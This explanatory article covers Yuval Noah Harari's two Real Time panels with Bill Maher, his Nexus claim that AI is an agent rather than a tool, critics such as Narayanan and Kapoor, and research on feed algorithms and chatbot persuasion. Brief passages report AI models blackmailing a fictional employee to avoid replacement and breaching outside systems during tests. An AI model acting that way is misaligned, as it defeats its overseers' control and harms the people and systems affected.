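# Bill Maher and Yuval Noah Harari on AI: Their Real Time Conversations

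## The two broadcasts and the book behind them

Bill Maher is an American comedian who hosts *Real Time with Bill Maher*, a weekly political talk show on HBO. Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who writes popular books about the whole of human history, the best known of which is *Sapiens*. By late 2024 he had sold more than 45 million books in 65 languages, according to *Yuval Noah Harari*, the Center for Humane Technology's transcript of a public conversation from that autumn. Harari joined Maher's panel on October 28, 2022 and again on September 27, 2024. AI took up a good part of the second discussion, but no written source suggests that it came up in the first.

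*Real Time* is an hour-long show that airs on Friday nights. Maher opens with a monologue, interviews one guest alone, leads a panel discussion and closes with "New Rules", a run of jokes that ends in a longer commentary. After the show, he and his guests answer viewers' questions in a segment called Overtime. Harari was a panelist both times. The one-on-one interview was with the film director Quentin Tarantino in 2022 (Warner Bros. Discovery, *REAL TIME WITH BILL MAHER October 28 Episode Lineup*) and the writer Fran Lebowitz in 2024 (Warner Bros. Discovery, *REAL TIME WITH BILL MAHER September 27 Episode Lineup*). A panelist responds to whatever Maher brings up from the week's news and shares the time with another guest, so he has no set time to lay out a thesis.

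About 740,000 people in the United States watched the first broadcast and about 730,000 watched the second. The first figure was near the bottom of the show's 2022 range of 650,000 to 950,000. The show's audience had shrunk by 2024, so the second was slightly higher than usual.

The guest lists for the five seasons from January 2022 to November 2026 contain no third appearance by Harari, so he and Maher have not resumed their 2024 argument on the show. Both of Harari's fellow panelists have been back since.

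### October 2022

Episode 617 aired eleven days before the midterm elections and one day after Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter. Harari was promoting *Unstoppable Us*, a history of humankind for young readers. He sat beside Gillian Tett of the *Financial Times*, whose book *Anthro-Vision* applies anthropology to business.

Maher began by asking the panel what had caused election denial, the refusal of candidates to accept results. Harari answered that everyone could agree "something is broken in the information system", according to *Quentin Tarantino Made the Case for Communal Moviegoing*, a recap of the episode in the online magazine InsideHook. Tett pointed to what she called "ultimate customization". People now put together playlists instead of listening to an album in the order its makers chose, and she thought they had come to treat politics the same way. She attributed much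 of the problem to the audience's habits, while Harari attributed it to the system that carries the news, though the recap includes only that one sentence of his reasoning.

The panel then discussed Musk, whom Maher admired and Tett was less enthusiastic about, before turning to social media. Harari spoke about the good and bad sides of its algorithms, the software that decides which posts each user sees. This is the closest the 2022 panel is known to have come to discussing AI. Maher complained about the lack of civics teaching in American schools, and Harari replied that young people in other countries take part in politics much more. He also said "Democracy is not elections", and pointed to Russia and Iran, which hold regular elections without being democracies. The panel ended by discussing climate change and whether people would ever cooperate enough to deal with it.

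Maher doubted that they would, and he looked to technologists instead. According to TheWrap's *Bill Maher Defends Elon Musk From Haters*, an account of what is evidently the same panel, he argued that asking everyone to conserve had failed and that the answer would have to be technological. "Do we really want to piss off the geniuses?" he asked. The remark is useful background for how he later talked about the people who build AI.

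Tarantino joined the panel for Overtime and compared writing a book with making a film. Maher closed by telling viewers to vote despite his cynicism. InsideHook's recap does not mention AI in the panel or in Overtime. The recap may have left it out, but it is plausible that AI did not come up, because OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later and political comedy shows seldom discussed AI before then.

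### The argument of *Nexus*

When Harari returned, he was promoting a new book, *Nexus: A Brief History of Information Networks from the Stone Age to AI*, published earlier in September 2024. He uses "information network" to mean a group of people, and now machines too, held together by the stories, records and messages they exchange. Churches, tax offices and social media platforms are examples.

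Harari starts the book from the claim that most information connects people rather than representing the world, and that it can do this whether or not it is true. He rejects the common view, which he calls naive, that information is a picture of the world and that more of it should therefore bring people closer to the truth. One of his examples is the Bible, which is a poor guide to the origin of our species or the causes of epidemics but has joined billions of people into lasting communities. A network needs some truth, since nobody can build an atomic bomb while getting the physics wrong. It also needs order, because the physicists depend on many other people to mine the uranium and grow the food, and a shared story gets strangers to work together on that scale. Fiction is often better at this than fact, because a storyteller can make it as simple and flattering as the audience likes, while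 the truth tends to be complicated and is sometimes painful.

Harari had been making the argument about stories for years. In a talk with the political scientist Ian Bremmer, presented in *Why the world isn't fair* by Bremmer's company, GZERO Media, he argued that shared stories underlie governments and laws, and that the ability to create them has also led to wars and exploitation. *Nexus* extends the argument to AI. In every earlier information network, people made all the decisions and created all the stories. A clay tablet can record a debt but can't decide to forgive it, and a printing press can copy a pamphlet but can't compose a new one. On Harari's account, AI is the first member of an information network that can do both. He drew the political conclusion in another part of the talk with Bremmer, in March 2024, quoted in GZERO Media's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2024): "AI is the first technology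 in history that can take power away from us". The IMF's *Yuval Noah Harari on Human Evolution and the AI Revolution* (2024), a podcast from the week after the *Real Time* panel, applies the worry to economies, which rest on trust. Because trust rests on shared stories, a change in who writes them puts it at risk.

A reader could accept Harari's history while doubting that present machines decide anything in the sense his argument needs. But the history helps explain why he thinks such machines would be dangerous. If networks routinely sorted truth from falsehood, a new source of endless stories would do limited harm, because the false ones would drop out. Harari uses the history to argue that networks don't do this unless people build a self-correcting mechanism, his term for an arrangement, such as elections, courts or a free press, by which a society finds and repairs its own errors. He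 contrasts the US Constitution, which tolerated slavery but contains a procedure for amending itself, with the Ten Commandments, which take slavery for granted and contain no such procedure.

### Maher before the panel

On June 28, 2024, three months before the panel, Maher's one-on-one guest was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who has long predicted that people will merge with their machines in an event he calls the Singularity. Maher told him that nothing had ever made him think about AI except "the one Spielberg movie I didn't like", according to InsideHook's *Bill Maher and Ray Kurzweil Debated AI on a New “Real Time”*. The remark shouldn't be taken quite literally, since his one-on-one guest eight months earlier had been Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology and a critic of the technology industry, according to Icon Vs. Icon's *Real Time with Bill Maher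 guest lineup revealed for Friday October 13th* (2023). But it fits his role with Kurzweil, at least at first, as a layman asking an expert to explain.

Kurzweil was hopeful. He granted that AI does not make art as a master would, and he described a hybrid intelligence in which people remain what they are now, "except we'll be a lot more intelligent". Maher then began to express doubts and raised "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny self-copying machines get out of control and consume everything around them. Kurzweil answered that nuclear weapons were also a threat, but the catastrophe had not come. Maher replied that AI has no equivalent of mutually assured destruction, under which each nuclear power holds back because it expects to be destroyed in retaliation. His objection is reasonable, because if deterrence is what has kept nuclear weapons unused, their record is little reason for comfort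 about a technology without a similar restraint.

Kurzweil said that technology has always eliminated some kinds of jobs and that new kinds would follow. When Maher asked which, Kurzweil didn't name any and instead said he didn't see it as humans against AI. Maher also worried about what a mostly virtual life would do to the human body, and at one point he said, "I don't even know if I want to live in this brave new world."

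When Maher met Harari that September, he was uneasy about AI but had no settled position on it. He had objected to Kurzweil about consequences, such as lost work or a disaster that nothing would deter. He did not dispute Kurzweil's picture of AI as an extension of the person who uses it, which Harari rejects. Maher's view later hardened. TheWrap's *Bill Maher Slams Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Other Tech Leaders* reports that in an April 2026 commentary he wanted to "shut the whole thing down" until someone understood it.

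### September 2024

Episode 673 aired the week world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The other panelist was Bremmer, who runs the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group. He and Harari had discussed many of the same topics in their talk that spring, and they agreed on the main points reported from the *Real Time* panel, while Maher was sceptical.

The fullest written account is InsideHook's *This Week’s “Real Time With Bill Maher” Covered the Local*, which goes through the panel as follows:

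- Maher brought up President Biden's warnings about AI in his speech to the UN that week.
- Harari said that people tend to solve a problem and then discover that it was the wrong one.
- Maher asked, in effect, what the right problem was, and Harari answered that AI is an agent and not a tool.
- Bremmer spoke of two types of governance and called for the United States and China to discuss AI arms control.
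- Harari defended human editors and regretted how much of their work algorithms now do.
- Maher called the UN a "joke", though one he would keep, and both guests defended it and the value of institutions.

The first five items seem to follow the order of the broadcast. The recap introduces the quarrel over the UN with a general remark about the panel's dynamics, so it is less clear when in the hour the quarrel took place.

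InsideHook's recap offers little to anyone who wants to quote the conversation. It quotes two remarks by Harari, a couple of phrases from Bremmer and a single word of Maher's on the UN. It paraphrases the rest, and adjectives such as "impassioned" and "convincing" are the recapper's opinion. Audio of the whole episode is available, for example through Anghami's podcast listing *Ep. #673*, which has no transcript.

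The Overtime discussion is even harder to reconstruct. The show's own video list, Real Time with Bill Maher's *Overtime*, includes a 15-minute, 41-second segment with Lebowitz, Harari and Bremmer. InsideHook's recap does not cover it, and no written account shows whether AI came up again. A clip of about three and a half minutes, titled "No Free Speech for Bots", appears next to it in the list. Its position suggests that it comes from the same night, and its subject suits the panel, but the title does not identify the speaker.

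Quotations from Harari's other appearances are easy to mistake for his remarks on *Real Time* because they all concern the same book, *Nexus*. PBS broadcast his interview with Walter Isaacson on September 16, and his conversations with the IMF and the Center for Humane Technology both came out in early October, soon after the *Real Time* panel. The Singju Post has the transcript of another conversation, with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, about why people who can split the atom still fail to tell truth from falsehood. These appearances are good evidence of what Harari meant by a phrase he used with Maher, but the evidence for what he said that night is the recap and the recording.

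## AI as an agent and an alien intelligence

The AI discussion on September 27, 2024 started from Joe Biden's final address to the UN that week. Biden had said that AI could bring unprecedented scientific progress but also carried "profound risks", according to Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence at 2024 United Nations*. When Maher brought the warning to his panel, Harari made his remark about solving the wrong problem, and Maher asked what the right one was. Harari answered that AI is "not a tool, it's an agent", so in his view it will need different handling from past breakthroughs. InsideHook reports no response from Maher.

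Harari shifted the question from AI's benefits and risks to what kind of thing AI is. Biden's formula of great benefits and great risks would fit nuclear power or genetic engineering about as well as it fits AI. Harari thought that people who misunderstood what AI is would prepare for the wrong danger.

Harari used nearly the same line about wrong problems that autumn in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a conversation with Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*. There he said the wrong problem was the robot rebellion of the *Terminator* films. He was worried about "AI bureaucrats", systems that decide, inside banks, armies and universities, who gets a loan or which building to bomb. He may have had the same contrast in mind with Maher, but only his shorter answer is on record for the show.

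### The argument in steps

Harari's argument has roughly this form:

1. No earlier invention could decide how people would use it.
2. AI can make decisions and come up with new ideas by itself.
3. So AI needs different handling from earlier technology.

The third step follows from the first two only with another premise, probably that societies have controlled dangerous technology mainly by controlling the people who use it. They license drivers and punish the owner of a misused gun. If the machine makes the decision, there may be no user to license, or the user may not know what the machine is about to do. Harari made part of this argument in the *Noema* interview. He said that nobody can anticipate everything an AI will do, because a system whose behaviour people could fully anticipate would not be an AI. He therefore thought it a mistake to assume that some built-in safety mechanisms and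 a few regulations would be enough.

That last inference seems too quick, because a system can be unpredictable in detail and still stay within firm limits. A chess engine plays moves that its programmers could not have predicted, but they know it will only ever play chess. The argument is much stronger for a system that can move money or run code on other people's computers.

### Printing presses, bombs and coffee machines

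In Harari's usage, a tool does nothing until a person decides how to use it, while an agent can make decisions and produce new ideas by itself. He counts the printing press and the atom bomb as tools because the owner of a press chooses what to print and a government chooses which city to destroy. *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he told a London festival in September 2023 that a human decided to bomb Hiroshima. In the same speech, though, he called AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself". A year later he said it was not a tool at all. His beliefs about AI don't seem to have changed much in between, so the word "agent" probably adds more emphasis than content.

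Harari's fullest test of what counts as an AI involves a coffee machine. He described it to the podcast host Rich Roll in an interview released a month after the *Real Time* panel and transcribed in The Singju Post's *Our AI Future Is Way Worse Than You Think* (2024). A machine that makes coffee as programmed and never learns is merely automatic. It becomes an AI if it has watched its owner for weeks, predicts that she would like an espresso and makes one before she presses a button. It is "really an AI" if it then tells her that it has invented a new drink, which Harari called Bestpresso, and has already poured her a cup.

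The example is clearer than the slogan, but it makes the slogan true partly by definition. Harari told Roll that a machine which cannot learn, decide and invent is "not really an AI", so everything he calls AI is an agent. This leaves open how many of the products sold as AI would meet his definition. Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of the AI industry, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, match photographs of faces, translate, play Go and generate text. A protein predictor learns from data but doesn't decide anything in Harari's sense. Harari would presumably agree that the label is applied too broadly, since he complained to Roll that investors now attach it to shoes, but then his claim is about only some of the systems called AI.

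It is also unclear whether a machine has to pass the whole test. Harari's favourite early example of machines making decisions is the social media recommendation algorithm, which learns and chooses but doesn't write the posts. It invents something only if discovering that outrage holds people's attention counts as an invention.

Harari himself described a case that is harder to classify under his definition. He told Gardels that he had spent months trying to find out how Israel used AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza. Everyone he talked to agreed that the software had greatly sped up the search for targets, but they disagreed about how closely people checked the results. Some said that the army bombed what the software picked out with very little human review, while others said that analysts checked each target thoroughly before anyone fired. Harari wasn't sure whom to believe and thought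 that practice had probably varied during the war. In the first account, the software was in effect deciding which buildings to bomb, while in the second it was closer to a very good tool, even though the software could have been identical in both. Whether a system is an agent in Harari's sense therefore seems to depend partly on how closely people check its work.

This fits Harari's view that AI gets its power from the institutions that use it. He told Gardels that the best corporate tax lawyer in America would be helpless on the savannah, but inside the legal system is stronger than all the lions in the world. He called the AIs of 2024 "idiots" outside their narrow fields, and thought they were dangerous because institutions were giving them the kind of power that lawyer has.

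### What "alien" adds

Harari also likes to read "AI" as "alien intelligence". The phrase does not appear in InsideHook's recap, so there is no written evidence that he used it with Maher, but he was using it at the time. It is in *Nexus*, and Center for Humane Technology's *‘A Turning Point in History’* (2024), a podcast episode released ten days after the broadcast, credits him with the phrase "alien AI agents".

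In the *Noema* interview, Harari defined an alien intelligence as one that thinks, decides and processes information in a fundamentally different way from humans, and added that AI isn't even organic. He told Roll that he also dropped the word "artificial" because it suggests an artifact that its makers control, and he thinks they control AI less every year. As an example of how AI differs from humans, he said that people need sleep and time off, and Wall Street trades only during the day on weekdays, while AI systems are always on. He wondered whether AI would have to adapt to human rhythms or people to AI's.

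Harari makes two claims, that AI is unlike us and that it is not under our control, and neither implies the other. A rider can usually control a horse even though their minds are quite different, and a teenager may disobey a parent even though their minds are very similar. The word "alien" makes it easy to infer the second claim from the first, and Harari's political conclusions depend mostly on the second.

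The first claim also faces an obvious objection: today's language models learned almost entirely from human writing. Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a computer science student at Oxford, develop a version of this objection in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026). They call language models "plot extenders" because the models continue patterns of meaning that people have already laid down. They compare this to how people think when they repeat inherited opinions without examining them, so on their view a language model is an extreme case of a familiar way of thinking.

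Harari would probably reply that he is talking about how the machine works, not what it learned from. His talk at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), offers some support for this. He said that an AI can read countless love poems and then describe love better than any poet, but that there is no evidence it has ever felt any. Another part of the talk makes his position harder to defend. To people who dismiss AI as glorified autocomplete, he replied that the human mind may not be doing anything so different, since nobody quite knows why a particular next word pops up. If that is right, AI is not fundamentally different from us, at least in how it handles words, and what remains alien is the lack of feeling behind them. By the summer of 2026 he may have been changing the metaphor himself. *尤瓦尔·赫拉利最新演讲*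 (2026) ("Yuval Harari's latest lecture"), a report of a talk at Oxford on the Chinese portal Sina, describes AI in its headline as a "native" of human language.

### Decisions, feelings and goals

Harari's definition of an agent does not require an AI to be conscious or to have its own plans. At Davos he said that AIs are obviously not persons, because they have no body or mind, but that they could still function as legal persons, with rights and duties under the law. Corporations already have this status, as do rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India, but human executives or trustees make the decisions for them. Harari argued that an AI will soon be able to manage a bank account or file a lawsuit without human help, and he asked the leaders in his audience whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons. He had also revised his old comparison of AI with tools, describing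 it as a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder.

Harari claimed more than he needed to about AI's goals when he told the Davos audience that AI agents had shown in the last four years that they "can acquire the will to survive". Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with their having no mind. He may only have meant that some models act as if they wanted to survive, and there is evidence for that. In one well-known test, an Anthropic model blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid being replaced. Archer and Suhendra discuss this case and another in which OpenAI's models breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that neither shows a machine going rogue, because a language model can only carry a plan forward, whereas a person can step back and question a plan that starts to produce absurd results, and by doing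 so makes it her own.

Whether or not they are right about what models can never do, an AI can cause the trouble Harari worries about without having goals of its own. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had entered real outside systems during security tests while recklessly pursuing the tasks it had set them. The models chose steps that nobody had asked for in order to complete those tasks. Similarly, the Bestpresso machine invents the drink, but the manufacturer gave it the job of pleasing the customer. These examples support the claim Harari made to Maher better than the one he made at Davos.

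### The "normal technology" objection

The most developed case against Harari's position is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They view AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and reject the idea of AI as an agent in determining its own future. They don't use "normal" to belittle AI, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable either.

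They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to adopt the products. Each happens at its own speed, so they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. That leaves time for organisations to adapt, and they predict that controlling AI will make up more and more of people's work. They also think Harari's kind of mistake could lead to drastic measures based on the fear of losing control of AI, which would make things worse if AI is a normal technology.

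Narayanan and Kapoor could accept everything Harari says about the coffee machine. Their essay is about the relation between technology and society, and they set aside whether a user is better off thinking of a particular system as a tool or as something like an intern. But they dispute the step from "this machine can make decisions" to "people are losing control". A bank's software decides on loans because the bank chose to let it, and the bank can reverse that choice.

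When Gardels mentioned the industry's assurance that it could always pull the plug, Harari asked how anyone would pull the plug on the Industrial Revolution. Even if a company can shut down one faulty system, a country can't switch off AI once its hospitals, schools and army all run on it. This is a good argument about dependence, but it also applies to electricity, so it does little to show that AI is a new kind of thing.

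Harari's answer to the comparison with earlier technology is weaker. People usually make it "to downplay its importance, or the danger", he said in London in October 2026, in a conversation published as The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). He then repeated that AIs are agents and not tools. But Narayanan and Kapoor say they are not understating AI's impact, and repeating the distinction doesn't answer someone who disputes what follows from it. He also argued that no less intelligent entity has ever controlled a more intelligent one, and that chickens don't control humans. But his own frequent observation that nuclear physicists take orders from ideologues suggests that intelligence doesn't determine who has control, at least among people. He could fairly reply that the gap in intelligence between a physicist and a politician is tiny compared with the one he expects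 between humans and AI. He and his critics are closer about the present than his distinction between agents and tools suggests, because he told the same audience that humans are still in control and can remain so if they make the right decisions.

Harari has also discussed the subject with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who now leads Microsoft's AI division. When The Economist first brought them together, they discussed, among other topics, whether AI "could ever have agency". Their November 2026 conversation, *On the Eve of Abundance*, appeared in The Humanist Review, a Microsoft publication, which describes it as about a future of vastly greater intelligence and whether that will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend.

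The same month, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace. This is less of a retreat than it may sound, since the original essay had already classed AI with electricity. They also offer evidence that bears on Harari's second premise. They write that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify but lags on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. So by late 2026 machines could clearly decide and invent, but much less reliably where the results were hard to check.

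According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The agents on sale in late 2026 arguably come close to that standard for work done on a computer.

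## Algorithms as editors and the danger to democracy

On the 2024 panel, Harari defended human editors and expressed frustration that algorithms now do so much of their work. InsideHook's recap covers this in one sentence and includes no reply from Maher or Bremmer. Two years earlier, Harari had told Maher that something was broken in the information system, and his remark about editors is the closest he is known to have come on the show to saying what was broken. He gave his reasons in *Nexus* and in his other interviews of autumn 2024.

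### Democracy as a conversation

Harari thinks of democracy as a conversation in which many people decide together what to do. In his interview with Sorkin, transcribed in The Singju Post's *We Can Split The Atom But Not Distinguish Truth*, he said that the ancient world had democracies only in tribes, villages and cities such as Athens, because millions of people spread across a kingdom lacked the technology to talk to each other. Large democracies appeared only after the newspaper and the inventions that followed it. Harari concludes that democracy depends on information technology, so a big change in that technology destabilizes it.

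The conversation lets a country admit a mistake. Voters try one party for a few years and, if its policies fail, try another. But elections alone can't guarantee this, since a leader who wins one may use the office to ensure they never lose again. Harari quoted President Erdoğan of Turkey, who compared democracy to a tram that you ride until you reach your stop. Because of this risk, Harari counts courts and a free press among the self-correcting mechanisms, and *Nexus* repeats the point he made to Maher in 2022 that elections are not the same as democracy.

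Editors matter in Harari's argument because finding out what happened takes a reporter time and money, while anyone can make up a story for free. If everybody publishes everything, Harari told The Jordan Harbinger Show, the truth sinks to the bottom. Someone has to help it get noticed, and he thinks whoever decides which stories get attention has more power than the people who write them.

His example for Sorkin was the New Testament. In the late fourth century, church councils at Hippo and Carthage settled which of the many Christian texts belonged in it. The councils included the First Epistle to Timothy, which tells women to be silent, and left out the Acts of Paul and Thecla, in which a woman preaches and leads a community. Harari probably overstates the councils' role, since they largely confirmed a list that many churches already used. But the example still shows how much can depend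 on selection, because both texts had existed for generations.

Harari says that this power is now passing to recommendation algorithms, which have a different aim from a newspaper editor's. Companies designed them to increase engagement, which in practice means keeping people on the platform for longer. In his interview with Roll in The Singju Post, he says the algorithms experimented on billions of users and learned that the easiest way to keep them there was to provoke greed, hate or fear. He blames this for how hard Republicans and Democrats now find it to talk to each other, and says the same has happened in Brazil, France and the Philippines.

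### Facebook in Myanmar

Harari's main example is Myanmar in the 2010s, where Facebook was, as he put it to Roll, basically the internet. Users posted cooking and biology lessons, sermons on compassion by Buddhist monks, and conspiracy theories that the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, were terrorists. Because hatred and fear held people's attention, Facebook's algorithms spread the conspiracy theories instead of the sermons. This propaganda intensified hatred of the Rohingya among the Buddhist majority and contributed to a campaign of ethnic cleansing between 2016 and 2018. The attackers killed thousands of Rohingya, raped tens of thousands and drove out hundreds of thousands.

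Harari says nobody at Facebook wanted this. He told Roll that its executives didn't know the Rohingya existed. By 2018, after reports of the killings had reached the company, it still had only a handful of people overseeing what millions of users saw, and they didn't speak Burmese. Harari doesn't excuse the managers, but he treats the case as an early example of AI acting as an agent.

The step from the feed to the violence is the hardest to establish. Myanmar's army led the campaign, and soldiers following orders don't need viral posts to act. Hateful stories would also have spread to some extent without a ranking algorithm, because people pass them on. Harari acknowledged some of this to Roll, saying that hatred of the Rohingya went back much further and that Facebook was one cause among others. That account is plausible, but nobody can tell from this case how much the algorithm added,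 because those years can't be rerun with a different feed.

### Whose speech is it?

Harari told Sorkin that when Amnesty International and the United Nations accused Facebook of contributing to the violence, the company answered that human beings had written the posts and it didn't want to censor them. Harari agrees that it shouldn't censor users. He thinks free speech includes the freedom to tell lies, and he doesn't want a "truth police". But he wants companies to be responsible for what their algorithms promote, though not for what their users write. He argues that if the editor of the *New York Times* put a hate-filled conspiracy theory at the top of the front page, the editor couldn't defend that decision by saying somebody else had written it.

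The distinction is useful because it allows someone to criticise Facebook's conduct in Myanmar without asking it to delete anything. It is less clear in practice, because a post that the feed never shows to anyone is still online but has no audience. Sorkin brought up Mark Zuckerberg's recent statement that he regretted suppressing some information during the pandemic. If Facebook had pushed that information far down the feed instead of removing it, the effect on public debate could have been much the same. The newspaper comparison also helps the companies in one respect, because an American editor's choice of front page is protected speech. The more an algorithm resembles an editor, the stronger the company's claim to the same protection.

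Harari's own examples raise doubts about whether human editors deserve the defence. He says the councils' choice shaped how billions of Christians thought about women for almost two thousand years, and the two modern editors he named to Sorkin were Lenin and Mussolini. He acknowledged the objection to Harbinger, saying people ask why the information market shouldn't be democratised instead of left in the control of elites. Part of his answer, in the Sorkin interview, is that institutions do suffer from corruption and outside influence, which is why a society needs many of them.

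This seems right, and it suggests that a better argument for human editors is that other people can see and criticise their choices, rather than that they choose well. A newspaper's readers all see the same front page, and a rival paper can attack it the next morning. Harari says that people now live in separate information "cocoons". A personalised feed has no common front page, so its mistakes are hard to correct because outsiders can't see what the algorithm chose.

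### What experiments on feeds have found

When *Nexus* came out, the best evidence did not support Harari's view. Researchers had worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to change what some users saw on Facebook and Instagram, and published the results in 2023. One experiment replaced the ranking algorithm with a chronological feed, and another changed how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) summarises both experiments as finding no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

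Piccardi and his co-authors suspected that these changes were too blunt, so they tested the effect of the content itself in an experiment that *Science* published in November 2025. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024, and had them install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four of them counted as polarising. For a week, the extension pushed these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

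People who saw fewer such posts ended the week feeling 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be from about 0.2 to 4 degrees. The participants were partisans who saw a fair amount of politics on X in the months before an election, and the researchers did not check whether the effect lasted beyond the day after the experiment.

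So what a feed selects can change how people feel about their opponents. The experiment gives less support to Harari's claim that hatred keeps people on the platform. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but polarising political posts got no more than moderate ones. Changing the feed also had no significant effect on how long people stayed or how often they shared. A week may be too short to detect a modest effect, but if the finding holds, companies could reduce the hostility at little cost to their business. They also wouldn't have to replace the software with a human editor, because Piccardi and colleagues used an algorithm to reorder the posts. However, the researchers had to decide what the algorithm should count as harmful, and someone who opposes bipartisanship on principle might reasonably object to having that view included.

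A larger experiment helps explain the earlier null results. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative in their opinions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had little effect.

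The asymmetry comes from the accounts people followed. The algorithm led them to conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. Turning off a feed after years of use is therefore a poor test of its effects. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, a summary of the research with 4,965 participants, points out that the studies with Meta couldn't show whether earlier exposure had already shaped people's views.

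Gauthier and colleagues also found that the algorithm demoted posts by traditional media, which is close to Harari's complaint. But the experiment measured a move to the right on particular issues, with no detectable change in which party people identified with. It doesn't show that the algorithm spread hatred or made democratic conversation impossible. If anything, it suggests that a feed's influence depends on the platform and who is active there.

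### Chatbots that join the conversation

The algorithms in Myanmar could only select from things that people had written. Harari expects chatbots to make matters worse because they can write and imitate affection. He told Roll that Hitler could force all of Germany to listen to a speech on the radio but had no way to mass-produce intimacy. AI systems can learn a person's emotional patterns over weeks and become something like a friend, and a friend is much more likely than an advertisement to change someone's vote. In his talk with Bremmer that March, according to GZERO Media, he called the likely result "a social weapon of mass destruction", since people who no longer trust one another can't hold a conversation.

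Two studies published in December 2025 tested part of this. In *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. For comparison, it puts the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point. Science in Poland reports that in Canada the effect was nearly three times as strong as in the United States, but fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the chatbot from using facts and data.

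The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, was much larger. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with one of 19 language models about political issues, for nine minutes on average. Training the models further made them as much as 51 percent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them as much as 27 percent more persuasive. Of the eight sets of instructions, the one that told the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a percentage point. "Deep canvassing", a technique that relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

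This result fits poorly with Harari's theory, which suggests that the personal touch should matter most. But a nine-minute chat with a stranger involves little intimacy, so the experiment doesn't show what a chatbot could do after months as someone's companion.

His view that fiction has a natural advantage over truth also gets mixed support. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by about 16 points, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30 percent of its factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. But telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can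 sway voters*.

Machines' advantage over people also seems to come from the quantity of claims they make. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched AI systems against 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and had spent about eight hours on paid research, but the AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap, which disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as a person. This result fits Harari's worry about a flood of information better than his worry about false friends.

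None of this shows that chatbots have decided an election. The participants had agreed to take part, while most voters can close the chat window, and in a real campaign the other side would have chatbots too. According to the journal's press release, participants in the *Nature* experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them, so the experiments did not test deception. The AI still changed some participants' minds, so a rule that chatbots must identify themselves, which Harari favours, might help people to trust one another online without making the chatbots much less persuasive.

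## Regulation, institutions and the dispute over the UN

The 2024 panel disagreed most clearly over the United Nations. Maher called it a "joke", although he said he didn't want it to disappear, and Harari and Bremmer defended it. Maher had already made fun of it in his monologue, joking that the one thing its visiting nations had in common was having bribed Eric Adams, the mayor of New York. InsideHook does not report the reasons Maher gave the panel, but it reports that Harari pointed out how long institutions take to build.

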